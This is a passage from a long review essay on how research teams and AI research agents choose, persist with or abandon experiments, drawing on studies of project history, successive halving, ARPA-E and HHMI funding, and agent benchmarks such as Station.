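Even a weak ranking can be useful when a few projects succeed enormously. For NIH grants, a gain of only 0.10 standard deviations comes to about 60 citations, roughly a fifth of the average grant's total. When the economists adjust for field, year and applicant, the gain is closer to a tenth of that total. Reading proposals costs far less than carrying them out, so a large funder should probably still use the scores, though a team that picks one project a year would hardly notice the difference.

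None of these studies tests the strong claim directly, because none gave a good research director the same proposals and a budget to spend on them. A model that beats hurried experts on 45 pairs might still do worse than someone who knows the laboratory and can ask its engineers questions. It might also do better, since the experts' majority judgment was no more accurate than chance.

A ranking made once also leaves out most of what happens after the work begins. These tests scored each proposal on its own result, so they didn't reward a ranking for choosing an experiment that would inform the others or penalize it for choosing two that overlapped. The order also stayed fixed once work began. In Si and colleagues' study, a researcher whose method failed in the first week had to finish it as written and report the failure, whereas in ordinary work they would have repaired the method or moved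 on to another.

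## Choosing the next experiment with and without the project's history

Most researchers would say that once a project is under way, the choice of the next experiment depends on the project's history, but they could mean three things. The choice might depend on past results, as when a team tries a lower learning rate after two high ones fail. It might depend on the order of those results, as with the filter whose scores rose after every repair, since the same scores in reverse order would have made it look hopeless. Or it might depend on experience that nobody wrote down, such as an engineer's feel for how filters go wrong.

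Past results can go into each candidate experiment's description, so only the order of those results and unwritten experience are problems for the strong claim. A judge given the results as an unordered list cannot recover their order, and a judge given a dated list may still ignore the dates.

The order of past experiments matters when each change builds on the last. Suppose a program scores 70. The team adds data and gets 74, then also trains for longer and gets 75, so longer training added 1 point. Someone who sees the two scores in an unordered list and assumes both changes started from the original program will think longer training added 5 points, and may well use the next run to train even longer. If the team had tested each change on a fresh copy of the original program, the results would mean the same in any order.

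### How much past results help

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much past results help a model predict new ones. They collected 2,653 records of AI experiments from nine settings. Every experiment in a given setting changed the same starting program, so the order of the experiments should carry no information. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much new changes would help, with and without the records from the same setting. Across the five settings in this test, the average rank correlation between predictions and results rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. When the model picked three experiments out of sixteen, the records reduced the loss from missing the best one by an average of 58%.

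In the one setting where 13 models were compared, access to the records mattered more than the choice of model. The weakest model with records (correlation 0.64) ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Letting Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest reasoning level raised it to 0.89. However, the models had records of 320 past experiments in that setting, and the team's filter has only four. The smallest collection, 34 records on training a model to write code, raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

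Records from other settings helped less and could be misleading. Variants of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, had mostly improved results elsewhere, so a simple formula based on the most similar past experiments predicted that one variant would help in a setting that already used Muon. The variant made results worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without any records. A useful record therefore has to include each experiment's starting point as well as its result.

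Language models have not always made use of past results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) reports that models were insensitive to having the outcomes shuffled among an agent's past experiments. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports a different result for experiments that look for genes with a particular effect. Every language model it tested made worse choices when it couldn't see which of its earlier choices had worked.

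Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, varied how much a model could see of its own project's history. After each round of experiments, the model decided whether to refine the best program so far, add something new to it, start again from the original program, or stop. On a forecasting task, the lowest error it reached was 0.430 with no history, 0.424 with only the last round and 0.417 with the full log. On an image-recognition task, its best accuracy under the same three conditions was 83.7%, 84.0% and 84.6%.

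The run without history also restarted from the original program every round, so it lost the improved code as well as the record of how the model had reached it. The gap between the run that saw only the last round and the run that saw the full log is better evidence about the record itself, but it is small, and comparing only the best result from each setting leaves room for luck. The main forecasting run shows how a longer record can help. In the first three rounds, the model tried several strong published designs, and none beat the original program. In the fourth, it reviewed all three failures, concluded that such designs didn't suit the task, and turned to relationships between the data series, which gave its first improvement. A model that had seen only the third round would have had much less reason to change course.

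### Research preference models

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built a judge into a research agent and measured how much further the agent got. The agent has 24 hours on one GPU to write code that trains a model and scores as well as possible on a given task. It keeps its attempts in a tree, where each node is a complete program with its score and each branch leads from a program to a modified version. With the judge, a typical step goes as follows:

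1. The agent picks the program with the best score so far.
2. It drafts 15 modified versions without running any of them.
3. The judge compares the drafts two at a time in a knockout. For each pair it reads both plans, both programs and a selection of earlier programs with their scores, starting with those nearest in the tree.
4. The agent runs the winner in full and adds it to the tree with its score.

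The judge must pick the draft more likely to lead to the best score after several more rounds of changes, so it can choose a draft with a bug over a working one with less potential. Foster and colleagues used comparisons because they had found language models unreliable at predicting a program's score directly. Because the judge doesn't score each draft independently, the study provides little evidence about whether taste can be split between proposals. It is relevant to whether taste can be split between moments, because the judge starts afresh each time and its only information about the project is what it reads.

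A second version of the judge also gets about five minutes to run pilot experiments before choosing. These are cut-down versions of the drafts, for instance with less data or fewer passes through it. The table shows the results on 20 tasks, with ten runs of each. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on record and 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose which draft to run | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
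|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Judge that reads | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Judge that also runs pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Oracle that runs every draft and keeps the best | 0.748 | not given |

The oracle is only a benchmark, since Foster and colleagues didn't count the time spent on the drafts it rejected. Measured against it, the reading judge captured about 42% of the possible gain and the judge with pilots about 70%. But the oracle always takes the draft with the best immediate score, so a good director might beat it by sometimes running an experiment for what it would teach.

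The gains are also less certain than they look in the table. A random run with either judge beat a random run without one on about 59% of tasks, and the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 50% for both. On that measure, the judge that ran pilots did no better than the reading judge. The agent also matched the unguided agent's final score slightly sooner with the reading judge than with the pilot judge, because pilots take time that could have been spent on full runs. Both judges worked within an agent that supplied earlier results, so the benchmark scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the history.

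### Reading about experiments and running them

Foster and colleagues tested the value of history separately, on 1,000 pairs of drafts from old runs, where both drafts in a pair were modifications of the same program. The judge had to pick the draft that eventually led to the better result, counting all the later programs that the agent built on it. Accuracy rose as the judge saw more earlier programs and their scores. Judgments whose written reasoning cited five or more earlier scores were also right more often than those that cited none (81% compared with 65%). This second comparison is weaker evidence, because a judge may find more scores to cite when the choice is easy.

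The same pairs also show what a judge gains from trying things out.

| Model | Basis for the judgment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reading | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reading | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | Pilots, 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | Pilots, 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | Pilots, 4 hours | 84.0% |

Only GPT-5 appears in both halves of the table, so the fair comparison is its rise from 64.7% to 78.5%, about 14 percentage points, with five minutes of pilots. Extending the pilots to four hours added less than 6 points more. These percentages don't translate directly into the benchmark scores, because in the full runs a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, did the judging, and the tasks involved text and tables instead of images, video and audio.

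Even for GPT-5, the two conditions differ in more than the pilots. The reading judge saw as many earlier programs and scores as would fit, while the instructions that Foster and colleagues print for the pilots include no earlier results. If those instructions are complete, a few minutes of experimenting with the two drafts helped more than reading the history of the search. Nobody tested the two together on these pairs, so adding the history to the pilots might have improved the choices further or made no difference. The five-minute limit is also approximate, because the program checks the clock only after an experiment finishes.

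Foster and colleagues' definition of the right answer probably makes the pilots look better than they are. The old agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so a draft that scored well immediately got more follow-up work and more chances to lead to something good. A pilot measures roughly that immediate performance. A draft with more potential but a low initial score would often have counted as the worse one only because the agent never returned to it.

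The model that made the final choice read the two programs and written summaries of what the pilots had found, so any advantage from the pilots had to come through that text. The pilots' success therefore doesn't prove that taste needs hands-on experience. Without the pilots, the model would have lacked facts that nobody had yet collected, and once someone collected them, a written report conveyed much of their value. This also fits Kanke's finding that agents gained no measurable advantage from their own reading, since they had not yet run anything either.

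*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that history and pilot experiments each improve an agent's results. Its agent turns each experiment into a short lesson on when the finding applies and what it implies for later choices. Before a resource-intensive experiment, the agent checks whether these lessons answer the question, and it runs a pilot of at most two minutes only if they don't. It scored 0.674 out of 1 on 25 machine-learning topics, compared with 0.565 without pilots and 0.506 without the collection of past experience.

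Some of that difference has little to do with choosing experiments. A language model assigned the scores, and half of each score depends on whether the code was well built and ran properly. Removing past experience lowered the mark for writing code from 0.911 to 0.671, perhaps because the agent repeated old mistakes. The other half depends on whether the results supported the agent's conclusions, so an agent could score well on it by drawing careful conclusions from a dull experiment.

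### What human projects do next

Few human projects leave a record as orderly as a tree of programs and scores, and published papers usually leave out abandoned attempts. Gong, Gu and colleagues recovered some of these attempts in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026), using public code repositories, which store each change with its date. From about 15,000 NeurIPS papers, they kept 599 whose repositories showed enough development before publication. A language model went through the changes in order, discarded routine ones such as reformatting, and grouped the rest into research decisions. The resulting dataset, ResearchTrails, contains 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. In one project, the researchers kept replacing their rule for spotting redundant pieces of an image or text, and several times went back to a rule they had dropped.

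Gong and colleagues then tested whether order matters. Claude Opus 5 studied 19 of the projects and wrote general advice on what researchers tend to do next. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read this advice and the first one, two or three decisions of another project, then predicted the next decision. A third model compared the prediction with the researchers' actual decision and scored it from 0 to 4, with up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and up to 2 for the same kind of action. The scores below are averaged over predictions from one, two and three decisions, on 134 projects that Opus 5 had not seen.

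| Source of the advice | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| No advice | 1.33 |
| Final papers only | 1.33 |
| Decisions in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Decisions in their true order | 1.62 |

Gong and colleagues shuffled the decisions within each project that the advice came from, but left the history of the project under prediction in its true order. Shuffling removed almost all of the benefit, and the pattern was much the same with a different scoring model. This loss is to be expected, because advice about which steps usually follow which depends on their order. The result shows that research projects tend to unfold in similar sequences, which are mostly not visible in final papers, but it doesn't show that two projects with the same results in a different order need different next steps.

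The advice suggests that the order of earlier steps in a project often matters little. Under it, the model lists what the project already has, such as a method, a dataset or a measure of success, and then predicts whatever is missing. For example, if there is data but no way to score the outcome, the next decision will probably be to define one. An unordered list is enough for that prediction. Only some of the rules, such as the one about testing the newest component, depend on the order.

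In a related test, predictions stopped improving once the model had seen about three to five earlier decisions, whereas the judge in Foster and colleagues' study kept improving as it saw more. One likely reason is that ResearchTrails records what researchers changed but generally not what they found. A few entries are enough to show how far a project has got, and more entries without results add little. When entries include scores, later ones can still rule out options.

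Similarity to the researchers' next step is also an odd measure of taste. The researchers later abandoned or replaced nearly a quarter of the decisions in the dataset, and a model that predicted every decision correctly would repeat them all. A model that proposed a better experiment than the one the researchers ran could score 0. The dataset also leaves out projects that never led to a paper. The measure does show whether a model understands how projects normally proceed, and even the best advice left plenty of room for improvement. When Gong and colleagues had Opus 5 write decisions that were deliberately related to the real one but different from it, these averaged 2.39, compared with 1.62 for the best predictions.

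The scoring also ignores specifics. A proposal to set the batch size (how many examples a model processes at once) to 32 earns full marks if the researchers set it to 128, and "replace the optimizer" earns full marks without naming a replacement. This is a reasonable choice because Gong and colleagues wanted to capture strategy, but a director who could only suggest replacing the optimizer, without saying what to use instead, would not help the team much.

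### What a written record leaves out

These studies suggest that decisions at different moments in a project can be judged separately fairly safely when the judge has the earlier results, but that judgments suffer when it doesn't. The form of the record matters too, because a full log soon becomes long and repetitive, while a summary may omit a result that a later decision needs. The agent in *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps both a summary and a full record. It rewrites a page of notes after every experiment and can look up the exact code or result of any earlier one. On 49 computer-science problems, it scored 6 to 7 points out of 100 higher than the best of three methods that show the model only a few selected ancestors of each program.

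*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that, on tasks such as answering questions and shopping online, agents relied heavily on raw records of earlier attempts but used condensed lessons inconsistently. In Wei and colleagues' study, adding condensed lessons to the raw records raised the agent's score only slightly, from 0.649 to 0.674.

No study here directly tests whether the order of a project's own results should change its next experiment. Wang, Liu and colleagues used experiments that all started from the same program. Foster and colleagues' judge read earlier programs and scores without a chronology. Wang, Gan and colleagues changed how many rounds the model could see, but not their sequence. A direct test would take few resources. One judge would get the project's dated log and another would get the same entries shuffled. Each would choose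 the next experiment, and someone would run both choices. The judges' choices should differ on a project like the filter, where each run built on the one before. If the shuffled log also included which version each run started from, the second judge could work out most of the order, and any remaining difference would probably be small.

Unwritten experience is harder to study with these agents because they have hardly any. Their language models don't change during a project, and anything an agent learns is stored as text it can reread, so a fresh copy with the complete transcript would be in the same position as the original. An agent can lose information when it condenses its notes, but it has no feel for the work beyond what the full transcript contains. A person who has spent six months on a project may well have a feel for it beyond what was written down. The success of agents that work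 from written records therefore can't show that a human director's experience would fit into such a record. Testing that would require comparing researchers who had done the work with equally able colleagues who had only read the log.

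## Deciding when to persist and when to abandon

A half-finished project and a new proposal come with different kinds of evidence. The team's filter has four results so far, three of them bad. Nobody has run the study of page order, so nothing has gone wrong with it yet, and a judge may favour it for that reason alone. The judge may also make the opposite mistake and treat the 600 hours already spent on the filter as a reason to go on. Ranking projects by the Gittins index avoids both mistakes because the index depends only on what each project may still yield, but calculating it requires odds that a research team rarely has. Philosophers of science have looked for a standard that requires only the record of the work so far.

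### Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories. Each programme has a core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and they adjust other assumptions around it when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive while these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating once the adjustments only explain away failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes this as a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of telling science from non-science. Popper held that scientists should give up a theory once the evidence contradicts it, while Lakatos thought they could reasonably keep one that faced many counterexamples.

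To apply the standard to the filter, a judge needs the scores and a dated note of what the team expected from each change. Suppose the engineer who noticed the missing tables predicts that keeping those pages will help most on questions about numbers. If the next run confirms this, the repair is progressive. It would not be progressive if the team had just adjusted the filter's threshold until the score rose, without expecting anything else to change. Both repairs could produce the same scores, so the judge needs the note to tell them apart.

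In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard never requires anyone to abandon a programme, because a degenerating programme may recover. In 1815, for example, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 counted against this for a century, until scientists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. If people may wait for such a recovery, Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?" Without a time limit the standard permits any decision, and any particular limit would be arbitrary.

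Lakatos conceded that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing. But he added that journals should refuse their papers and foundations should refuse them money. On this view, the researcher may persist indefinitely, and the advice to stop applies to the funder, who has to compare the programme with others.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separated two questions that Lakatos had treated as one. He argued that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems so far, but may pursue the one that is now solving problems fastest. Suppose an older filter beats unfiltered text by 2 points and hasn't improved in a year. The team's own filter has gained 3.3 points over three repairs, or 1.1 per run, but now beats unfiltered text by only 0.3. Under Laudan's rule, the team would use the old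 filter and keep working on the new one. The rate of progress is a separate score for each project, and anyone can compute it from a dated log. But relying on it means assuming that the recent pace will continue, and the study of page order has no score because it hasn't started.

More recent work describes reasons for pursuit that a new idea can also have. In "Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons" (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher lists several, including that a theory is easy to test, comes with a useful analogy or suggests new experiments. None of these is evidence that the theory is true, so a judge who ranks projects by how likely their ideas are to be right is not ranking them by how worthwhile they are to pursue. Jamie Shaw, in "On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness" (2022), draws on Feyerabend to challenge the idea that there could be even minimal criteria for what is worth pursuing.

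Feyerabend's objection has less force against a ranking than against a verdict on a single project. The team only has to judge that 500 hours would probably achieve more elsewhere, not show that the filter is hopeless. The end of the quarter also sets a time limit that doesn't depend on the filter. But the team still has to estimate how likely the filter is to recover, and none of these philosophers explains how.

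### Dropping the weaker half

Engineers who tune machine-learning models also decide many times a day whether to continue or abandon a candidate, and some use a rule to decide. Successive halving gives every candidate a short trial, drops the worse half, doubles the length of the trial and repeats. With eight candidates and a full run of eight hours, the trials last one hour for all eight candidates, two hours for the best four, four hours for the best two and eight hours for the last one.

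| Round | Candidates | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

This takes 32 hours, half the 64 needed to run all eight in full. If the survivors can resume where they stopped instead of restarting, the total falls to 20. The rule is close to the strong claim in its simplest form, because each candidate's score is just its latest result, and nobody has to know how the candidates work or why one is behind.

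It fails when the candidate that would finish best starts slowly. Suppose two of the eight score as follows.

| Candidate | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 | 66 | 69 | 70 |
| Slow | 50 | 60 | 70 | 78 |

If at least four candidates score above 50 after the first hour, the rule drops the slow one, even though it would have reached 78 with more time. Laudan's rate of progress would favour the slow candidate after two hours, since it would gain 10 points in the second hour and the quick one only 6, but the rule makes its first cut after one hour.

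Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar, who applied successive halving to tuning in 2016, showed that if each of two candidates is less than half their final gap away from its own final score, the better one must already be ahead. Here the final gap is 8 points, so both must be less than 4 points from their final scores. After four hours the slow candidate is ahead but still 8 points short of its final score, so the condition doesn't guarantee that lead. A team can check this condition only if it already knows the final scores, or at least how such scores usually rise.

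Hyperband, an extension by Lisha Li and colleagues, avoids committing to one length for the first trial. For an eight-hour maximum it would run four separate contests of 32 hours each:

- eight candidates that start with one hour;
- six that start with two hours;
- four that start with four hours;
- four that run for the full eight hours.

A slow starter like the one in the table is safe if it is assigned to either of the last two contests. Random assignment puts 8 of the 22 candidates (36%) in those contests. Hyperband therefore protects some slow starters without anyone having to recognise them, but it uses 128 hours.

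Both methods need a measure that means the same for every candidate. Half-trained models can be compared by test score, but there is no such score for half-finished explanations of how a model works. A flawed measure can also lead the methods to drop the wrong candidate. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an agent that was improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts wildfires. Its two main candidates had global scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within the noise. The higher-scoring one made predictions for northern forests much worse, lowering the score there by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. Successive halving on the global score would have kept the higher-scoring candidate and dropped the better one.

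### Managers who can change a project

Successive halving ends seven projects out of eight, but ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology, stopped only 25 of 440 completed projects early, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*. Yet its program directors review every project each quarter, and the law requires them to recommend ending those that fail to meet expectations.

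The directors rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it may not recover. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. Of the red projects that continued, 66% were still red in the next quarter and the rest had improved. Some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end.

Most of the directors' decisions were about how to continue a project. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the share with any change is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't record changes within a milestone. On average, projects also gained half a year and $0.2 million,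 on top of a typical award of $2.3 million.

A ranking that compares "continue the filter" with "start the page-order study" leaves out the option of continuing the filter with a smaller aim. That option may be the best one, but someone has to think of it before any rule can score it.

The National Academies committee argued against a fixed rule such as ending every project after two red quarters. That rule would sometimes end a project because its leader was ill or had a family emergency, which a director could recognise as temporary. As with the professor's broken leg, though, people who are allowed to make exceptions may make too many. The recoveries don't show that ARPA-E's directors avoided this, because the director who rates a project can also lower its target, so a project can turn from red to green whether or not the work has improved.

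Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data to study these choices in *Know when to fold 'em*. They found that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or schedule the staff had cut were also less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The staff may have recognised weak projects and limited the loss, or the cuts may have disrupted the work. The data can't separate these explanations because the cuts weren't assigned at random, and the National Academies committee notes that a control group would be hard to build.

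ARPA-E also provides some evidence about whether the person deciding needs to have followed the project. Directors usually stay for three years, and 70% of projects changed director at least once. After adjusting for the type of organisation and the project's initial size and length, Goldstein and Kearney found no link between a change of director and whether the project ended early or finished green or red. Projects that changed director were somewhat more likely to file a patent application. So a newcomer with the quarterly reports may judge about as well as the person who wrote them. However, the research team usually stayed the same and could tell the newcomer whatever the reports left out.

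### Promising not to stop

The prospect of a project being abandoned can also affect which projects researchers choose. If they expect to lose their funding after a bad year, they will avoid ideas that are likely to produce one. Suppose a safe project is worth 4 to a funder, while a bold one has a 30% chance of being worth 20 and otherwise fails in its first year. After a failure, the funder would save 1 by ending its support at once, but a researcher who expects that will choose the safe project. If the funder promises to continue support anyway, the researcher can choose the bold project, which is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 1 = 5.3. This is more than 4, so the funder does better by making the promise, even though it would prefer to break it after a failure.

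The economist Gustavo Manso developed a formal model of how promising to tolerate early failure encourages people to try new approaches. Someone who makes every decision afresh from the current situation can't be relied on to keep that promise. The remedy is to include the promise in the project's description and give it weight in the score. The argument depends on people worrying about their careers, so it may not apply to AI agents.

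In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tested the idea on biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds selected scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction freely, and keeps funding them for two years after ending their appointments. NIH funds specified projects, typically for three to five years, and is less forgiving at renewal. HHMI's first review is also lenient in practice. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at that stage, and a scientist's recent achievements didn't significantly affect the outcome. At the second review, it ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and recent achievements did significantly affect the outcome.

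Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 HHMI investigators with 348 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH funding. After adjusting for differences in earlier records and trends, they found that HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more papers overall, 97% more papers in the most-cited 1%, and 35% more papers that were cited less than anything the scientist had published before. The HHMI investigators thus seem to have taken more risks, some of which failed.

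For the first three years after appointment, the two groups produced about the same, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. This timing is especially relevant to stopping rules, because a funder who compared the groups after three years would have seen no reason to prefer the more patient arrangement.

Selection is a bigger problem for this comparison than for the one at ARPA-E, because the HHMI chooses scientists for their promise. Universities nominate them, and expert panels may be good at spotting people who are about to do exceptional work. Adjusting for past papers can't remove a difference that the panels saw but that isn't in the data. The HHMI also offers more money, detailed feedback and freedom to change topic, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect comes from tolerating early failure. HHMI investigators published no more papers per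 dollar than NIH-funded researchers did. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the approach would work as well for scientists with more ordinary records.

They also describe Mario Capecchi, who in 1980 asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project, within four years had strong evidence that it worked, and shared a Nobel Prize for the method in 2007. The grant funded this work, but by his own account NIH would have ended his funding without strong results in time. As with Hinton, people tell his story because he succeeded.

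### Agents that gave up early and carried on late

AI agents have trouble deciding when to persist, even though they have no careers to protect. Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their central research questions and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The researchers behind the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

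The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and a good deal of debugging, with only minor technical help. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small tests, and had 110 hours left. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. One of the original authors called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents started with their boldest idea and tested each idea too weakly,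 so they ended up with the least interesting one.

After that, the agents made the opposite mistake. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to look for a new approach. They could start fresh copies of themselves with no memory of the failed attempts, but rarely used them to restart. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Human researchers seem to change course more readily, since they later abandoned or replaced nearly a quarter of the decisions that Gong and colleagues recorded.

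No single setting for persistence would correct both mistakes. More patience would have helped in the first ten hours but hurt later. The agents needed to test bold ideas properly before rejecting them, and then to notice that what was left wasn't worth finishing.

The reviews may also have been less useful as a warning than they seem. The reviewing program rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether it could have recognised a good one, and an agent that restarted after every rejection might never have finished anything. The instructions also required a paper and didn't let the agents report that the work had failed, which may have led them to write up negative results. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, but their marks were so low that bias probably didn't change the outcome.

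Kirgis and colleagues gave the same question about tabular data to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program. The agent spent most of its effort moving from one hypothesis to another and began a larger test of one only after it had used most of its money. It ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used artificial ones, but it too ended with a negative result and no new method. The researchers plan to test more papers and to add Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

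### Rules imposed from outside

Kirgis and colleagues required the agents to explore for at least 48 hours, but another copy of the model could waive this minimum if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still settled too soon.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes a stricter version in Station, an environment where six agents based on three companies' models do research side by side. A run lasts 300 ticks, and every agent acts once per tick. An agent must submit a research proposal to a supervisor agent and commit to the proposed direction for at least 60 ticks. The supervisor may not suggest directions and approves nearly any proposal that is relevant and complete. Its main job is to refuse requests to change course early, unless the work has become impossible.

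Every 50 ticks, each agent must also stop and review its own work as if it were an outside expert. Some of the review questions are about whether the agent has jumped between directions after a few failures, and others are about whether it has been stuck on one futile method. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews even if the agent normally runs on another model.

The researchers gave Station the questions behind three recent conference papers without the papers' findings, and it recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4%, and three versions of AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. The researchers then reran one of the tasks, on how a game-playing program plans its moves, without the supervisor or the periodic reviews. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, with the largest losses among findings that required building on earlier ones.

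Station kept most of its lead without the two mechanisms, since the other systems recovered at most 19.2% on this task. The two mechanisms account for about 18 percentage points of that lead. Everything else that distinguishes Station, including its mix of models and the internal library of papers that agents write for one another, accounts for at least 39.

The test also can't show whether the supervisor or the reviews matter, because the researchers removed both together. Either could account for the whole difference, or each might work only alongside the other. Agents stayed with a direction for an average of 67.0 ticks with both mechanisms and 55.5 without them, probably because of the supervisor. But this longer persistence may not have produced the extra findings. The reviews also include advice to look for novel ideas, break problems into parts and avoid overclaiming, any of which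 could help regardless of how long an agent persists. After 71.7% of the reviews, agents went on to deepen or check their current work, but they may do that most of the time anyway. Testing each mechanism alone would separate their effects, preferably on several tasks, since the present comparison rests on three runs of one task.

Another result makes long persistence look less important. Station recovered 61.2% of the findings in the first 100 ticks, and the next 200 added only 1.5 percentage points. An agent works alone for its first 20 ticks, which leaves time for about one commitment before tick 100. The later work may have produced good findings that weren't in the original papers, which this measure wouldn't count.

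A minimum commitment also applies to bad ideas. An author of the paper on game-playing programs rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. The supervisor would have held agents to these low-rated proposals as firmly as to good ones.

Srinivasan and Paragiri also stopped letting their agent, which worked on the wildfire model, decide when to finish. With instructions alone, the agent tended to settle on the first explanation it could defend and write its report. Adding a paragraph to the instructions that encouraged it to borrow ideas from other fields changed where it started but not when it stopped. They then put the agent inside a program that checks its work whenever it stops and can send it back to work. A second copy of the same model, GPT-5.5, judges whether the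 agent has met the task's requirements.

In two reported cases, the program prevented an early stop. In one, the agent had to try combinations it had skipped. It still concluded that the original model was best, so the extra searching only made the negative result more convincing. In the other, the program kept the agent from finishing with a candidate whose advantage was within the noise. These cases show that an outside check can make an agent search for longer, but two cases are too few to show that the extra searching is usually worthwhile.

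### Who sets the rule

These results suggest that persistence may not require much taste. Station's supervisor does not choose directions. Srinivasan and Paragiri's judge is the same model as the agent it checks, so its judgment is presumably no better, but it can act after the agent has decided to stop. A minimum commitment also fits the form of the strong claim, because the team can add a large bonus to the score of any project in its first 60 ticks, provided that the description includes the starting date. The team can then continue the project without having to remember why it seemed worthwhile.

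The other interpretation is that people with judgment had already done the difficult part of deciding when to persist. Station's designers knew how long a run would last. They had also seen how agents waste time, and they wrote review questions about specific habits, such as building endless diagnostic tools. The HHMI can be lenient in its first review because it has chosen its scientists so carefully.

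If a rule sets how many hours to spend on a direction before moving on when nothing has worked, the outcome can depend heavily on that number. Suppose a researcher has 300 hours, one direction in four is good, and a good direction needs 60 hours before it shows any promise. A commitment of 60 hours allows five attempts, with a 76% chance that at least one is good. A commitment of 100 hours allows only three attempts and lowers the chance to 58%. With a commitment of 50 hours, the researcher will abandon every good direction ten hours too soon. The rule is simple to follow, but whoever sets it has to know roughly how long a good direction takes to show promise.

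Both readings are partly right. The rule replaces many decisions to persist with one judgment about timing, much as fixed weights replace many decisions about importance and novelty. That judgment may be fairly easy for small experiments on familiar problems and much harder for a new kind of research. The evidence so far favours an enforced minimum over letting the agent decide when to stop, but only for current agents, which stop too early. It does not extend to the choice of what to commit to.

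A laboratory could use its own records to estimate how long to continue a project before abandoning it, by checking how long its past successes took to show promise. But the records are biased towards projects that succeeded quickly, because the laboratory abandoned some slow ones before they could succeed. To correct for this, it would occasionally have to continue a randomly chosen project past its usual stopping point.

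## Separating the choice of experiments from carrying them out

Senior scientists often choose what to study and leave the experiments to students and engineers. A laboratory could have an AI judge make those choices instead. But most senior scientists spent years running experiments first, and they can still go and see the ones under way. If good choices depend on that direct contact, a judge that only reads reports will make worse ones. The best-known arguments for this dependence come from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how physicists learn from one another.

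### Sensing a good problem

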